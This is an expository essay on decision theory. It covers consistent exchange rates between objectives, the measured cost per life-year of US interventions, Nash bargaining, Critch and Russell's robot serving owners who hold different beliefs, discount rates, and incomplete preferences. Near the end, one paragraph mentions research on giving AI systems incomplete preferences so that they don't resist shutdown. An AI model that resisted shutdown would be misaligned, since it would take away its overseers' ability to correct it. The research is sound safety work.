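Rules about how money may be spent can also keep prices different. If a donor gives $1 million on condition that the hospital spends it on transplants, Robert can't use it for nurse training. The difference in price then doesn't show that he missed an improvement, because the better plan isn't among his options, though it may be among the donor's.

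Robert may also value some lives more than others, such as one 10-year-old's life as much as five 70-year-olds' lives. He then no longer wants to save the largest number of people, but he still needs a consistent exchange rate between the two groups. Yudkowsky shows why with an example about trading fruit. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, so she would have done better not to trade. Her first trade makes sense only if an orange is worth at least 4 apples to her, and her last only if it is worth at most 3.

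The hyperplane theorem gives the general result. Suppose an agent faces several decisions, the choice in one doesn't restrict the others, lotteries are available, and scores add up across decisions. If the agent's total scores are Pareto-optimal, they maximise some weighted sum. That weighted sum is the sum of the weighted sums from the separate decisions, so each choice must maximise the weighted sum for its own decision, using the same weights. Conversely, if every choice maximises its weighted sum under the same positive weights, the total is Pareto-optimal.

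### Anger at the comparison

Yudkowsky took Johnny's case from a psychology experiment. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) studied *sacred values*, which a community considers too important to trade for ordinary goods such as money. They gave 228 people one of eight versions of a story about Robert. In half of the versions, he faces a "taboo" trade-off between saving Johnny, aged five, and spending the $1 million on things like better equipment and higher salaries for doctors. In the other half, he faces a "tragic" trade-off, because there is only one liver and another boy needs it just as much. The stories also varied in whether Robert decides quickly or after long thought, and in whether he saves Johnny.

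The researchers combined several ratings into an index of outrage from 1 to 7. In the taboo versions, average outrage was 1.51 when Robert chose Johnny quickly and 3.43 when he chose Johnny after long thought. When he chose the hospital's other needs, it was 5.14 if he decided quickly and 5.71 if he decided after long thought. In the tragic versions, long thought instead reduced average outrage, from 4.37 to 3.18.

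Hesitating counted against Robert, but his final choice mattered more. When he hesitated and then saved Johnny, he scored below the middle of the scale. Yudkowsky therefore overstates the main result when he summarises it as most people being angry with Robert for even considering the question.

The story mentions equipment and doctors but not the patients they might save. Mentioning the patients would make the trade-off look more like a tragic one, and *Thinking the unthinkable* (Tetlock, 2003) reports that people often accept taboo trade-offs when someone presents them as tragic or routine. *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000) also found that asking people to think of counterexamples had some effect on values they had said they would never trade off. So people's refusal to compare may partly depend on how someone describes the choice. But a hospital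 that refuses to discuss the price of a life still spends its money, and an observer can work out what each life cost.

### Measured prices in the United States

*Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (1995), by Tammy Tengs and colleagues, compares such prices across 587 American interventions, from vaccination to pollution control. Some saved more money than they cost, while others cost over $10 billion per year of life saved. The median cost per life-year was $19,000 for medicine, $48,000 for injury prevention and $2.8 million for the control of toxins.

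Tengs described a follow-up study in a 1997 report for NCPA, an American think tank. For 185 of the interventions, the team had national figures for costs and benefits, and experts estimated how widely each was used. Together these interventions cost $21.4 billion a year and saved about 592,000 years of life. Spending the same money on the most cost-effective ones would have saved 1,230,000 years of life. The team found no relationship between how cost-effective an intervention was and how widely it was used.

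Tengs also tested four ways of prioritizing ten of the interventions on a budget of about $210 million. Starting with the interventions that affect the most people would save about 9,000 life-years. Starting with those that save the most life-years, or those with the lowest total cost, would save about 8,400. Starting with the lowest cost per life-year would save 9,325, compared with 7,645 under the actual spending pattern.

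Screening black newborns for sickle cell anaemia cost $236 per life-year, but a fifth of them went unscreened. Controlling radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants cost $5.4 million per life-year. A proposed transfer of $45,000 a year from the plants to screening would save 192 life-years and, at $5.4 million per life-year, lose about three days of life. This is an improvement if the only objective is the total number of life-years. If the safety of people near the plants is a separate objective, it isn't a Pareto improvement, because they would be slightly less safe. But someone who defends the existing spending on those grounds must value a year of life for people near the plants about 23,000 times as much as a year of a newborn's life.

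The lawyer Lisa Heinzerling disputed the size of the possible gain, which the researchers put at about 60,000 lives a year. Her main objection, in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform* (2002), concerns money that nobody was spending. Of the 185 interventions, 90 were environmental measures, and the US Environmental Protection Agency had never implemented 79 of them. Yet Tengs said that the study had assumed zero use for only 20 interventions. The researchers must therefore have treated at least 59 of the 79 as in use to some extent, and may have reallocated money that didn't exist.

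Heinzerling also found that the list contained duplicates, including five entries for emission controls at phosphorus plants, and that the study left out benefits such as preventing non-fatal illness and protecting ecosystems. The study also discounted future years of life by 5% a year, so a year of life 42 years from now counted as about an eighth of a year. This put measures against cancer at a disadvantage, because cancer often develops decades after exposure.

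Tengs (2002), in *A Response to Lisa Heinzerling's Article*, stood by the conclusion that reallocation could save more lives for the same money. Heinzerling (2002) recounts in *Reply to Dr. Tengs’ Response* that Tengs defended the estimates of use as expert judgements and pointed out that the study had ignored some benefits of non-environmental measures too. But Tengs still didn't say which unimplemented rules the experts had counted as partly in use, or why.

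I wouldn't rely on the figure of 60,000 lives. A few reliable comparisons are enough to support the smaller claim that some programmes pay much more per life-year than others. But a high price doesn't prove waste, because a rule that also protects rivers may be worth its cost to someone who values rivers. It also isn't clear who could move the money, since the study counted private as well as public spending, and no official can transfer a phosphorus company's compliance budget to a maternity ward.

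### Bargaining anew in each decision

In the discussion of *A fungibility theorem*, Wei Dai objected to Nisan's conclusion on the grounds that exchange rates could differ between choices. A decision procedure has to choose from many possible option sets, and it can select a Pareto optimum from each even if no single set of weights fits all its choices.

Wei Dai's example of such a procedure was the *Nash bargaining solution*, named after the mathematician John Nash. It starts from a *disagreement point* d, the scores that two parties get if they fail to agree. Among the attainable points that are at least as good as d for both, it selects the one with the largest product of gains,

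(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂).

If both parties can gain, this point is Pareto-optimal, because any Pareto improvement on it would have a larger product.

Suppose two parties face two decisions, each with a disagreement point of (0, 0), and each party's scores add up across the decisions. The first decision's options are (10, 0), (0, 2) and all lotteries between them. If (10, 0) has probability p, the expected scores are (10p, 2 − 2p). Their product is 20p(1 − p), which is largest when p = ½, so the parties agree on (5, 1). The second decision's options are (2, 0), (0, 10) and all lotteries between them, and the same calculation gives (1, 5).

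| | Decision 1 | Decision 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash bargaining in each decision | (5, 1) | (1, 5) | (6, 6) |
| Equal weights in both decisions | (10, 0) | (0, 10) | (10, 10) |

Both bargains are Pareto-optimal, yet their total, (6, 6), is worse for both parties than (10, 10), because the two bargains require different weights. (5, 1) is a maximum in the first decision only if the weights are in the ratio 1 to 5, and (1, 5) is a maximum in the second only if the ratio is 5 to 1. In the first decision, the second party can give up 1 point to give the first party 5, and the first party can return the favor at the same rate in the second decision. If they make both trades, each gains 4 points.

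The Nash solution misses this because it doesn't depend on the units of utility. If we multiplied the second party's scores in the first decision by 5, the parties would still toss a fair coin. Not depending on units is useful when nobody can compare the parties' utilities. But bargaining separately in each decision also ignores how much more the first party cares about the first decision than about the second, even though that only requires comparing the first party's own scores.

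If the parties bargain once over both decisions, the Nash solution is (10, 10), so the loss comes from bargaining over each decision separately. The same issue arises for an agent that is unsure which moral theory is right. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, examine the idea of treating moral theories as delegates who bargain over what the agent should do. The result can depend on whether the delegates bargain over one decision or over everything the agent will ever do, and bargaining over everything is hard to carry out.

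One commenter on Nisan's post suggested finding the range of weights that fits each decision and choosing from the overlap. Here the ranges don't overlap, so the parties can't keep both bargains while using a single set of weights. The commenter also suggested fixing the weights in advance by some rule, such as how much each party paid into a common fund. This keeps the weights consistent, but the parties can't derive the rule from Pareto-optimality.

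### Choosing a policy before the decisions arrive

Nisan replied that the agent should apply the Pareto test to its whole procedure, using a prior over the option sets it may face. Every procedure then has an expected score on each objective, and these scores form a single convex set to which the theorem applies.

This reply works even if the agent will face only one of the decisions. Suppose each has a probability of ½. If the parties bargain after learning which one they face, their expected scores are ½(5, 1) + ½(1, 5) = (3, 3). If the agent instead follows a policy of choosing (10, 0) in the first decision and (0, 10) in the second, their expected scores are (5, 5). An agent will choose this policy under any weights with a ratio strictly between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, so a rough estimate of the weights is good enough.

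But the parties must commit to the policy in advance. If the first decision arrives, the second party gets nothing under the policy, whereas bargaining would have given it an expected 1. That party will want to renegotiate, and if the first party expects this, the arrangement may never start. Nisan's argument explicitly assumes that the agent can make such commitments and ignores the difficulty of computing the best policy.

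Wei Dai replied that different priors lead to different weights. We can check this by letting the parties bargain once over whole policies while we vary q, the probability that they will face the first decision.

| q | Nash bargain over policies | Expected scores | Weights that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (10, 0) in decision 1; in decision 2, (2, 0) with probability 2/9 and (0, 10) otherwise | (1.4, 7) | only 5 to 1 |
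| 0.5 | (10, 0) in decision 1; (0, 10) in decision 2 | (5, 5) | any from 1 to 5 up to 5 to 1 |
| 0.9 | in decision 1, (10, 0) with probability 7/9 and (0, 2) otherwise; (0, 10) in decision 2 | (7, 1.4) | only 1 to 5 |

When q is 0.1, the first party expects to gain little from the first decision and has to get something from the second. When q is 0.9, the positions are reversed. The bargaining rule is the same in all three rows, but no single set of weights fits all of them. Weights inferred from the agreed policy therefore reflect the parties' beliefs about the future as well as how much each party counts.

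Another commenter proposed a prior over priors. If q is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, its average is 0.5, and the parties could commit to the policy in the middle row before learning which value is right. This restores a single set of weights, but the parties must still choose the prior over priors. Nisan added a note to the post conceding that the weights that improve on an agent's current policy depend heavily on its beliefs, and that it's unclear whether the agent should use its present beliefs or its earlier ones.

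### Whether the weights can guide the agent

We had to find what the parties would agree on before we could work out the weights in the table, such as 5 to 1 when q is 0.1. The weights also came last for the AI that would only recompute its owners' bargain.

Nisan's reply concerns an agent that has a settled prior, can commit itself and cares about expected totals. It shows that if no single set of weights fits all the agent's choices, some other policy would give it more on at least one objective and no less on any other. Wei Dai shows that the agent can avoid this loss without ever computing a weighted sum, and that avoiding it doesn't settle which prior or weights to use. Nisan and Wei Dai eventually agreed that part of their dispute came from confusing whether a policy maximises a function with whether the agent following it calculates that function.

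Computing a sum may still be the easiest way to stay consistent, and the agent doesn't always need to solve the whole problem first. Robert can announce a price per life, ask each programme how much it could spend before saving another life would cost more than that, and adjust the price until the answers add up to his budget. Suppose he has $25 million for the two programmes from earlier. At $250,000 per life, they request $25 million and $14.1 million, which is more than he has. At $150,000, they request only $9 million and $5.1 million. At $200,000, they request $16 million and $9 million, which is the best division, and neither programme needs to know anything about the other.

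Robert can find the price this way because he has one objective and a fixed budget. Two parties with different utilities, or one agent with two values, have no budget they can use to check whether their weights are right.

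## Acting for parties whose beliefs or time preferences differ

The argument for using the same weights in every decision depends on the parties agreeing on the probabilities. If they disagree, a Pareto-optimal policy may have to change the weights as evidence comes in.

### A bet on the colour of a cake

Critch and Russell (2017) demonstrate this in *Servant of Many Masters* with a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each of them values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. The robot will see the colour before it divides the cake.

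| Policy | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|
| Always halve the cake | 20 | 20 |
| Give it all to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green | 0.9 × 30 = 27 | 0.9 × 30 = 27 |

By their own beliefs, both do better under the second policy, which amounts to a bet on the colour.

A robot that looks at the cake and then maximises a weighted sum with fixed weights can't carry out this bet. With equal weights, halving the cake scores 20 + 20 = 40 and giving it all to one person scores 30, so the robot halves the cake whatever its colour. With unequal weights, it still halves the cake if the larger weight is less than twice the smaller, and always gives the whole cake to the person with the larger weight if it is more than twice. If it is exactly twice, the two options tie and the robot could let the colour decide, but the person with the smaller weight still never gets more than half.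 So under any fixed weights, at least one of them expects 20 or less.

### Deriving the change in weights

The hyperplane theorem still applies to whole policies if we calculate each party's expected utility using its own beliefs. Suppose a Pareto-optimal policy maximizes the sum of the two parties' expected utilities with weights w₁ and w₂. Let Pᵢ(o) be the probability that party i assigns in advance to observation o, and let Eᵢ[Uᵢ | o, a] be the utility it expects from action a after updating on o.

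1. If the policy chooses action a(o) after observation o, party i's expected utility in advance is Σₒ Pᵢ(o)Eᵢ[Uᵢ | o, a(o)].
2. The weighted sum for the two parties is therefore Σₒ (w₁P₁(o)E₁[U₁ | o, a(o)] + w₂P₂(o)E₂[U₂ | o, a(o)]).
3. What the robot does after seeing red affects only the term for red. To maximise the whole sum, it must maximise each term separately.

After observing o, the robot should weight party i by wᵢPᵢ(o), the party's starting weight times the probability that party gave to o. The robot should also judge how well each action serves a party by that party's own updated beliefs. With several observations, Pᵢ(o) becomes the probability that party i gave to the whole sequence, given the robot's actions.

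If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, their weights after red are 0.9 and 0.1, or 9 to 1. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 9 × 30 = 270, halving it scores 9 × 20 + 20 = 200, and giving it all to Bob scores 30. After green, the weights are 1 to 9 and Bob gets the whole cake. If Alice and Bob were each only 60% sure, the weights after red would be 3 to 2 and the robot would halve the cake. Both would want this, because the bet would be worth only 18 to each of them, while half the cake is worth 20.

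When the parties share the same beliefs, P₁(o) and P₂(o) are equal, so the ratio of the weights never changes and the result is Harsanyi's fixed weighted sum.

Critch and Russell's own proof uses an imaginary coin. The robot acts as if a coin toss had picked either Alice or Bob as the person whose beliefs about the world are true and whose utility is the right one to maximise. The starting weights are the coin's probabilities, and Bayes' rule updates them. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017), an earlier version of the work, suggests that someone who updated this way might feel that they were answering a moral question by observing the world. But the colour of the cake matters only because of the bet, and is no evidence about who deserves the cake.

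### What the result assumes

The derivation requires that the robot can choose at random between whole policies before it starts, because this makes the set of expected scores convex.

The robot must also remember everything it has observed. Suppose there is a second cake, and Alice and Bob are as confident about its colour as they were about the first, whatever colour the first turned out to be. If the first cake is red and the second is green, the weights are 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.1 × 0.9, which are equal, so the robot halves the second cake. Under this rule, each party expects 27.9 from the second cake, compared with 27 if the robot forgets the first colour and repeats the bet.

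Finally, the parties must have common knowledge of the policy and of each other's priors, an assumption Critch and Russell call critical. It means Alice has already considered why Bob expects a green cake and still disagrees. Otherwise she might suspect that Bob knows something she doesn't, and Critch suggests she might accept a smaller weight in exchange for his information.

Pareto-optimality doesn't determine the starting weights. Critch notes that a policy of serving only the first party is Pareto-optimal, although the second would never agree to it. Parties may also misreport their beliefs. Suppose the starting weights are equal and Alice claims to be only 50% sure that the cake is red. If the cake turns out to be red, the weights become 5 to 1 and she still gets all of it. If it turns out to be green, they become 5 to 9, which is close enough for the robot to halve the cake. By her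 real beliefs, Alice now expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29, while Bob expects only 18, less than if the robot always halved the cake.

### After one side has lost the bet

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018), Desai, Critch and Russell built an agent that follows this rule and tested it on a simulated frozen lake, a grid with two goals. One party wants the agent to reach goal 1 and believes that every move succeeds. The other wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that a fifth of all moves slip onto the wrong square.

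On a lake where every move succeeded, the agent first headed for goal 2. Each successful move multiplied the first party's relative weight by 1/0.8 = 1.25, so after eight moves it had grown about sixfold, and the agent turned towards goal 1. On a slippery lake, the first move failed. The first party had considered this impossible, so its weight fell to zero and the agent went to goal 2. A party that is certain of something can therefore lose all its influence after one observation that contradicts it.

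Desai and colleagues also used simulations to estimate how much reward the losing party would expect at each step. On the lake without slips, the second party's expected reward stayed high until the agent turned away from goal 2, then fell sharply. They note that a party in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation.

Bob has the same temptation. Once the cake turns out to be red, he knows he will get nothing, whereas halving it would give him 20. He can't propose a Pareto improvement, because anything he gets comes out of Alice's share. But he may try to block the robot, so the bet needs the same advance commitment as the policies in the previous section. Critch and Russell accept that their contracts are useful only if the parties remain willing to uphold them after one side has lost.

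Once the colour is known, halving the cake is also Pareto-optimal, so an agent can find the bet only by comparing whole policies in advance.

In hindsight, the contract can even be worse for both of them. Suppose three cakes turn out to be red, green and green. Alice gets the first, they share the second, and Bob gets the third, so each has a total of 50. If the robot had halved all three, each would have had 60. In the previous section, changes in weights like these meant that the agent had missed an improvement. Here both parties wanted the weights to change, because each expected to win and end up with about 84.

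### Agreement that rests on conflicting beliefs

For a single cake, whatever its colour, the bet yields a total utility of 30 and halving the cake yields 40. Alice and Bob both prefer the bet only because each thinks the other is wrong. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls this *spurious unanimity*, meaning that people prefer the same option for conflicting reasons.

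Mongin imagines an observer who must rank options on behalf of a society. The fact that people prefer an option isn't enough reason to rank it higher, since they may be expressing a taste or overlooking consequences, so the observer has to consider their reasons. If everyone prefers the option but for conflicting reasons, the observer can't accept all of those reasons and has no basis for choosing between them. The unanimity then counts neither for nor against the option.

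In Mongin's example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to a fast-growing neighbour. Some expect it to end a way of life they consider backward. Others love that way of life and expect the bridge to bring a few conveniences without threatening it. Mongin argues that an international organisation shouldn't treat their agreement as a reason to pay for the bridge.

Spurious unanimity is easy to produce. If two people rank two outcomes in opposite ways and have different beliefs, then under standard assumptions there are infinitely many bets that both would accept. Spurious unanimity also explains an impossibility theorem that Mongin proved in 1995. If people's beliefs and utilities differ enough, a group can't satisfy the full Pareto condition and also maximise expected utility using a single set of beliefs, unless one member's beliefs or utilities dictate the group's. Allowing for less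 precise beliefs doesn't solve the problem. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) shows that spurious unanimity can arise even if everyone has the same *set* of possible priors.

The theorem doesn't apply to Critch and Russell's robot because the robot's utility for a division of the cake depends on the cake's colour. In *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty*, Mongin and Pivato (2019) derive a similar rule, under which a society's priorities may depend on what happens. They consider this flexibility an advantage, but concede that the objection about spurious unanimity still applies to the rule.

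Another response is to weaken the Pareto condition. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, use the example of two gentlemen who agree to a duel. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to not fighting and −5 to losing, and each is at least 85% sure that he will win. Each therefore expects a utility of at least 0.1 from the duel (0.85 − 0.75), although their utilities will add up to −4 whoever wins.

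Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler's *restricted Pareto condition* applies only to options for which everyone agrees on the probability of every outcome. If all members are indifferent between two such options, the group must be too. They prove that a group that maximises expected utility meets this condition if and only if its utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities, plus a constant, and its probabilities are a weighted sum of theirs. As in Harsanyi's theorem, the weights can be negative. If Alice and Bob have equal weights in both sums, the group considers red and green equally likely and halves the cake.

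This condition leaves out many ordinary deals, because the people who make them often disagree about the probabilities. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) gives the example of Agnes, who is 90% sure that her start-up will succeed but doesn't want to risk her own million dollars. Barry thinks the chance is only 30%, but he is willing to provide the million in return for half the profit. Both would still want the deal if they shared either Agnes's belief or Barry's.

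The paper therefore accepts a Pareto improvement if all the affected parties would prefer it under some single belief. The bet on the cake fails this test because Alice prefers it to halving the cake only if the probability of red is above 2/3, and Bob only if that probability is below 1/3. Trades based on different tastes pass. The paper treats them differently on the grounds that beliefs, unlike tastes, can be wrong.

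### Objections to averaging beliefs

People can also agree about a probability and all be wrong, as another of Mongin's examples shows. Suppose that 1% of the balls in an urn are white and the rest are black. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. An observer then asks each of them how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn was even. Someone who drew a black ball will say 99%, and someone who drew a white ball will say 1%. If both say 1%, the observer can infer that both drew white balls. The number was therefore two, so the right answer is 100%, even though the average of their answers is 1%.

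Mongin and Pivato call this problem *complementary ignorance*. Pivato and Tchouante (2024) explain in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* that the restricted Pareto condition is vulnerable to it, since people may agree on a probability only because each has seen different evidence.

In the urn example, the problem disappears if the two people hear each other's answers, since each can then work out that both balls were white. Critch and Russell's common-knowledge assumption means the parties have already taken each other's beliefs into account. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people who start with the same prior can't disagree about a probability if their current estimates are common knowledge. Alice and Bob must therefore have started with different priors, so pooling their evidence wouldn't end their disagreement.

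Pivato and Tchouante also object that the result of averaging beliefs depends on whether it is done before or after updating by Bayes' rule. Suppose two people give a hypothesis probabilities of 10% and 90%, and then see evidence that is nine times as likely if the hypothesis is true. Averaging first gives 50%, which the evidence raises to 90%. Updating first gives 50% and about 98.8%, which average about 74%. A geometric average, which Dietrich proposed in 2021, avoids this inconsistency. So does an ordinary average whose weights shift, as Critch and Russell's do, toward whoever gave the evidence a higher probability. In this example, the second person's weight rises from 50% to 82%, and the average of the updated beliefs is again 90%.

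Pivato and Tchouante conclude that we should separate the ethical question of how much each person's welfare counts from the evidential question of what the group should believe. These are different kinds of question, so there is no reason to expect one theorem to answer both.

These arguments don't require the robot to refuse the bet. Mongin's argument concerns what an observer has reason to endorse, and Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler say explicitly that they aren't arguing against the duel itself. Critch and Russell want contracts that both sides will sign, so it matters how the contract looks to each side beforehand. They hope, for example, that such contracts will make nations more willing to share a powerful AI system instead of racing to build their own.

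The case for the bet is weaker if the robot knows more than its owners. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, points out that the bargain is then worse for the parties as a group than it needs to be, and recommends trying to bring their beliefs together. If the robot knows that the cake is red, offering the bet is just a way of giving Alice the cake. The bet is therefore reasonable for a robot that only carries out a contract, but not for one that is supposed to judge for itself what is good for both owners.

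### One agent whose beliefs change

A single agent can also disagree with its earlier self. Nisan left open whether an agent should judge improvements by its present beliefs or its earlier ones.

If the agent has one prior, updates it by Bayes' rule and maximises a fixed weighted sum of its objectives, a policy that is optimal beforehand also prescribes an optimal action after every observation that had a positive probability. This is a standard result of Richard Bellman's, which Critch and Russell restate. The weights don't shift, because all the objectives use the same beliefs.

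The choice matters if the agent's beliefs change for no good reason. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that a cake is red and pays 26 for a ticket that pays 30 if it is. Then, without new evidence, it becomes 90% sure that the cake is green and sells the ticket for 4. Each trade had an expected gain of 1 by the agent's beliefs at the time, but together they cost it 22 whatever the cake's colour. If it had foreseen the change, it could have refused the first trade or bound itself not to make the second.

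We could treat the agent's two sets of beliefs as two parties and apply Critch and Russell's rule. Unlike Alice and Bob, these parties share a utility function U. If the weights add up to 1, the robot's sum,

w₁P₁(o)E₁[U | o, a] + w₂P₂(o)E₂[U | o, a],

ranks actions by their expected utility under the single prior w₁P₁ + w₂P₂, updated on o. So the agent acts like an ordinary Bayesian who is unsure which of its two priors to trust. Evidence changes how much it trusts each one, and nobody wins or loses a bet. The agent still has to choose the starting weights. If it thinks that its earlier beliefs were simply a mistake, it has no reason to give them any weight.

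### Objectives with different discount rates

Weights may also have to change when everyone agrees on the facts but the objectives have different *discount factors*. A discount factor is the number by which a reward's value is multiplied for each period of delay. With a factor of 0.9 per day, a reward of 1 tomorrow is worth 0.9 today.

Pitis considers an agent that values both play and work. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5. A day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. If the agent adds the two objectives with equal weights, it compares them over two days as follows.

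| Decision | Value of playing | Value of working |
|---|---|---|
| Today, judged today | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Tomorrow, judged today | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Tomorrow, judged tomorrow | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Today, the agent's best plan is to play now and work tomorrow, which it values at 0.77. But tomorrow it will prefer to play again, so it will play on both days, which it values today at only 0.75.

The loss is much larger if the days go on forever. From today's point of view, playing once and then always working is worth 3.20, always working is worth 3.00, and always playing is worth 1.00. The agent keeps planning to start work tomorrow, so it always plays.

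Pitis proves that this kind of problem is unavoidable if the combined reward depends only on the current state and action. Pitis assumes the conditions of Harsanyi's theorem, with objectives in place of individuals, so the agent must maximise a weighted sum. Pitis also assumes *dynamic consistency*, meaning that today's ranking of tomorrow's options must match tomorrow's ranking.

Let V₁ and V₂ be the values under each objective, as of tomorrow, of everything that happens from then on, and let γ₁ and γ₂ be the objectives' discount factors. Today, the agent ranks plans for the future by w₁γ₁V₁ + w₂γ₂V₂. Tomorrow, if the weights w₁ and w₂ haven't changed, it will rank them by w₁V₁ + w₂V₂. If both weights are nonzero and V₁ and V₂ can vary independently, the two rankings are guaranteed to match only if γ₁ = γ₂.

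Pitis's remedy is to multiply each objective's weight by its discount factor after every period. In the example, the weights tomorrow are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Playing then scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and working scores 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the agent works as planned. It only has to remember one extra number for each objective. The rule has the same form as Critch and Russell's, with discount factors in place of the probabilities the parties gave the evidence.

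People with different discount factors can also make deals that both prefer, such as an ordinary loan at interest. Suppose Alice's discount factor for money is 0.9 and Bob's is 0.5. If Alice lends Bob 7 today and he repays 10 tomorrow, Alice gains 9 − 7 = 2 in today's values, and Bob gains 7 − 5 = 2. Bob may regret the loan tomorrow, so it needs commitment as much as the bet does, but their agreement is not spurious, since it needn't depend on either of them being wrong.

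A drawback of Pitis's remedy is that it lets the first day's preferences control all later days. After ten days, play gets less than 0.3% of the weight that work gets, even if the agent enjoys playing as much as ever. Such control is harder to defend if the periods are generations of people, because each generation would have to carry out its ancestors' plans.

Pitis therefore also proposes *historical discounting*, which moves the weights part of the way towards the current generation's own preferences in each period. In one example, the agent gradually comes to value only occasional play. If the first day's preferences keep all the weight, the agent plays once and then works forever, which is worth 3.200 by those preferences. If the weights move a tenth of the way in each period, the agent plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day. This plan is worth 3.105 by the first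 day's preferences, only about 3% less, and it includes the occasional play that the later days' preferences favour.

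## Handling options that the agent does not rank

The rules in the previous section change an agent's weights over time, so the agent must start with some. But an agent may have no weights and prefer one option to another only when the change is a Pareto improvement. In the original example, such an agent prefers B to A and E to B, but does not rank C, D and E against each other. It has *incomplete preferences*, meaning that for some pairs of options, it neither prefers one nor considers them equally good.

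### Ties and gaps

Failing to rank two options is different from being indifferent between them. If an agent finds C and D equally good, adding half a point to one of C's scores makes C better, but if the agent doesn't rank C and D, it may still not rank them after that improvement.

For example, suppose an agent is sure that the first objective deserves between 40% and 60% of the total weight, but can't narrow this down. It prefers one option to another only if that option does at least as well across the whole range and better somewhere in it. Option C scores (8, 1), so its weighted sum is 3.8 at the 40% end and 5.2 at the 60% end. Option D scores (1, 8), so its sums are 5.2 and 3.8. Each option has the higher sum at one end, so the agent doesn't rank them. Adding half a point to C's first score raises its sums to 4 and 5.5, but 4 is still below D's 5.2 at the 40% end. The agent prefers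 C only if at least 3.5 points are added to C's first score.

The completeness axiom rules out gaps in an agent's ranking of options. In 1962, Robert Aumann called it "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory (quoted in Lederman 2023, *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*). He thought that the other axioms also describe real people inaccurately, but he found completeness hard to accept even as an ideal, because it is unclear why a rational person must have a definite preference between every two lotteries. Nau's *The shape of incomplete preferences* shows that if we drop completeness from a standard set of axioms, a convex set of expected utilities represents the agent's preferences, much like the range of weights in the example.

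Philosophers also use the bonus test to argue that real preferences have gaps. Someone who can't choose between two careers often still can't choose after one of the salaries rises slightly, so the careers can't have been equally good. Raleigh objects in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring* that this argument assumes transitivity. We could instead assume completeness, treat the careers as equally good before and after the rise, and conclude that transitivity fails. The argument therefore works only for someone who already has a reason to give up completeness.

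One possible reason is that intransitive ties can lead to losses. Suppose an agent considers y exactly as good as x, and also exactly as good as x⁺, a slightly better version of x. If it swaps freely between options it finds equally good, it may exchange x⁺ for y and then y for x, and end up worse off. But an agent with gaps in its ranking would have the same problem if it swapped freely between options it doesn't rank, so it needs some rule for dealing with them.

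### Keeping what you have

*Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) describes an agent that trades only for something it strictly prefers. When it doesn't rank two options, it keeps whichever it already has. An indifferent agent would swap back and forth as long as trading is free.

Wentworth's example is an agent that prefers any topping to a plain cheese pizza, and prefers pepperoni and mushrooms together to either alone. It won't trade pepperoni alone for mushrooms alone, or the reverse. It acts like a two-member committee in which one member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and either can veto a trade, so the committee makes only trades that are Pareto improvements for its members. With finitely many options, a committee of this kind can reproduce any preferences that don't run in a circle. Mathematicians call the smallest number of members needed the *order dimension* of the preferences,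 and in the pizza example it is two.

Nobody can lead such an agent through a cycle of trades that leaves it worse off than when it started. Each trade raises the sum of the members' utilities, as in the earlier proof that Pareto improvements come to an end, so the agent never returns to a pizza it has traded away.

A single utility function can agree with every preference the agent has, but it doesn't explain why the agent keeps whichever topping it has, because it must rank pepperoni above, below or level with mushrooms. Wentworth therefore suggested using committees instead of utility maximisers to model markets, where the outcome can depend on the order of trades, and possibly to model people.

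Some economists also treat a person who values a good more once they own it as several selves, one for each situation in which the person might choose. They count an option as better for the person only if it is a Pareto improvement for the selves. Mandler (2016) shows in *Distributive justice for behavioral welfare economics* that this can make the Pareto test almost useless. Every division of goods close to an optimum may be another optimum, and an optimal economy can remain optimal after it becomes slightly polluted. Mandler recommends comparing divisions by sums of utilities instead, which can single out a best division even when individuals have gaps in their preferences.

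### The pizza contract

Wentworth argued that the committee wastes nothing, but withdrew this claim after a counterargument from Nate Soares. The counterargument was worked out in full in response to a proposal to give AI systems incomplete preferences so that they don't resist being shut down. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) presents the current form of that proposal.

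In *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023), John and David share a pizza and can each veto any change of topping. Their utilities are as follows.

| Person | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either. We can't treat these disagreements as ties, because mushroom and pepperoni would then each tie with anchovy, and so with each other.

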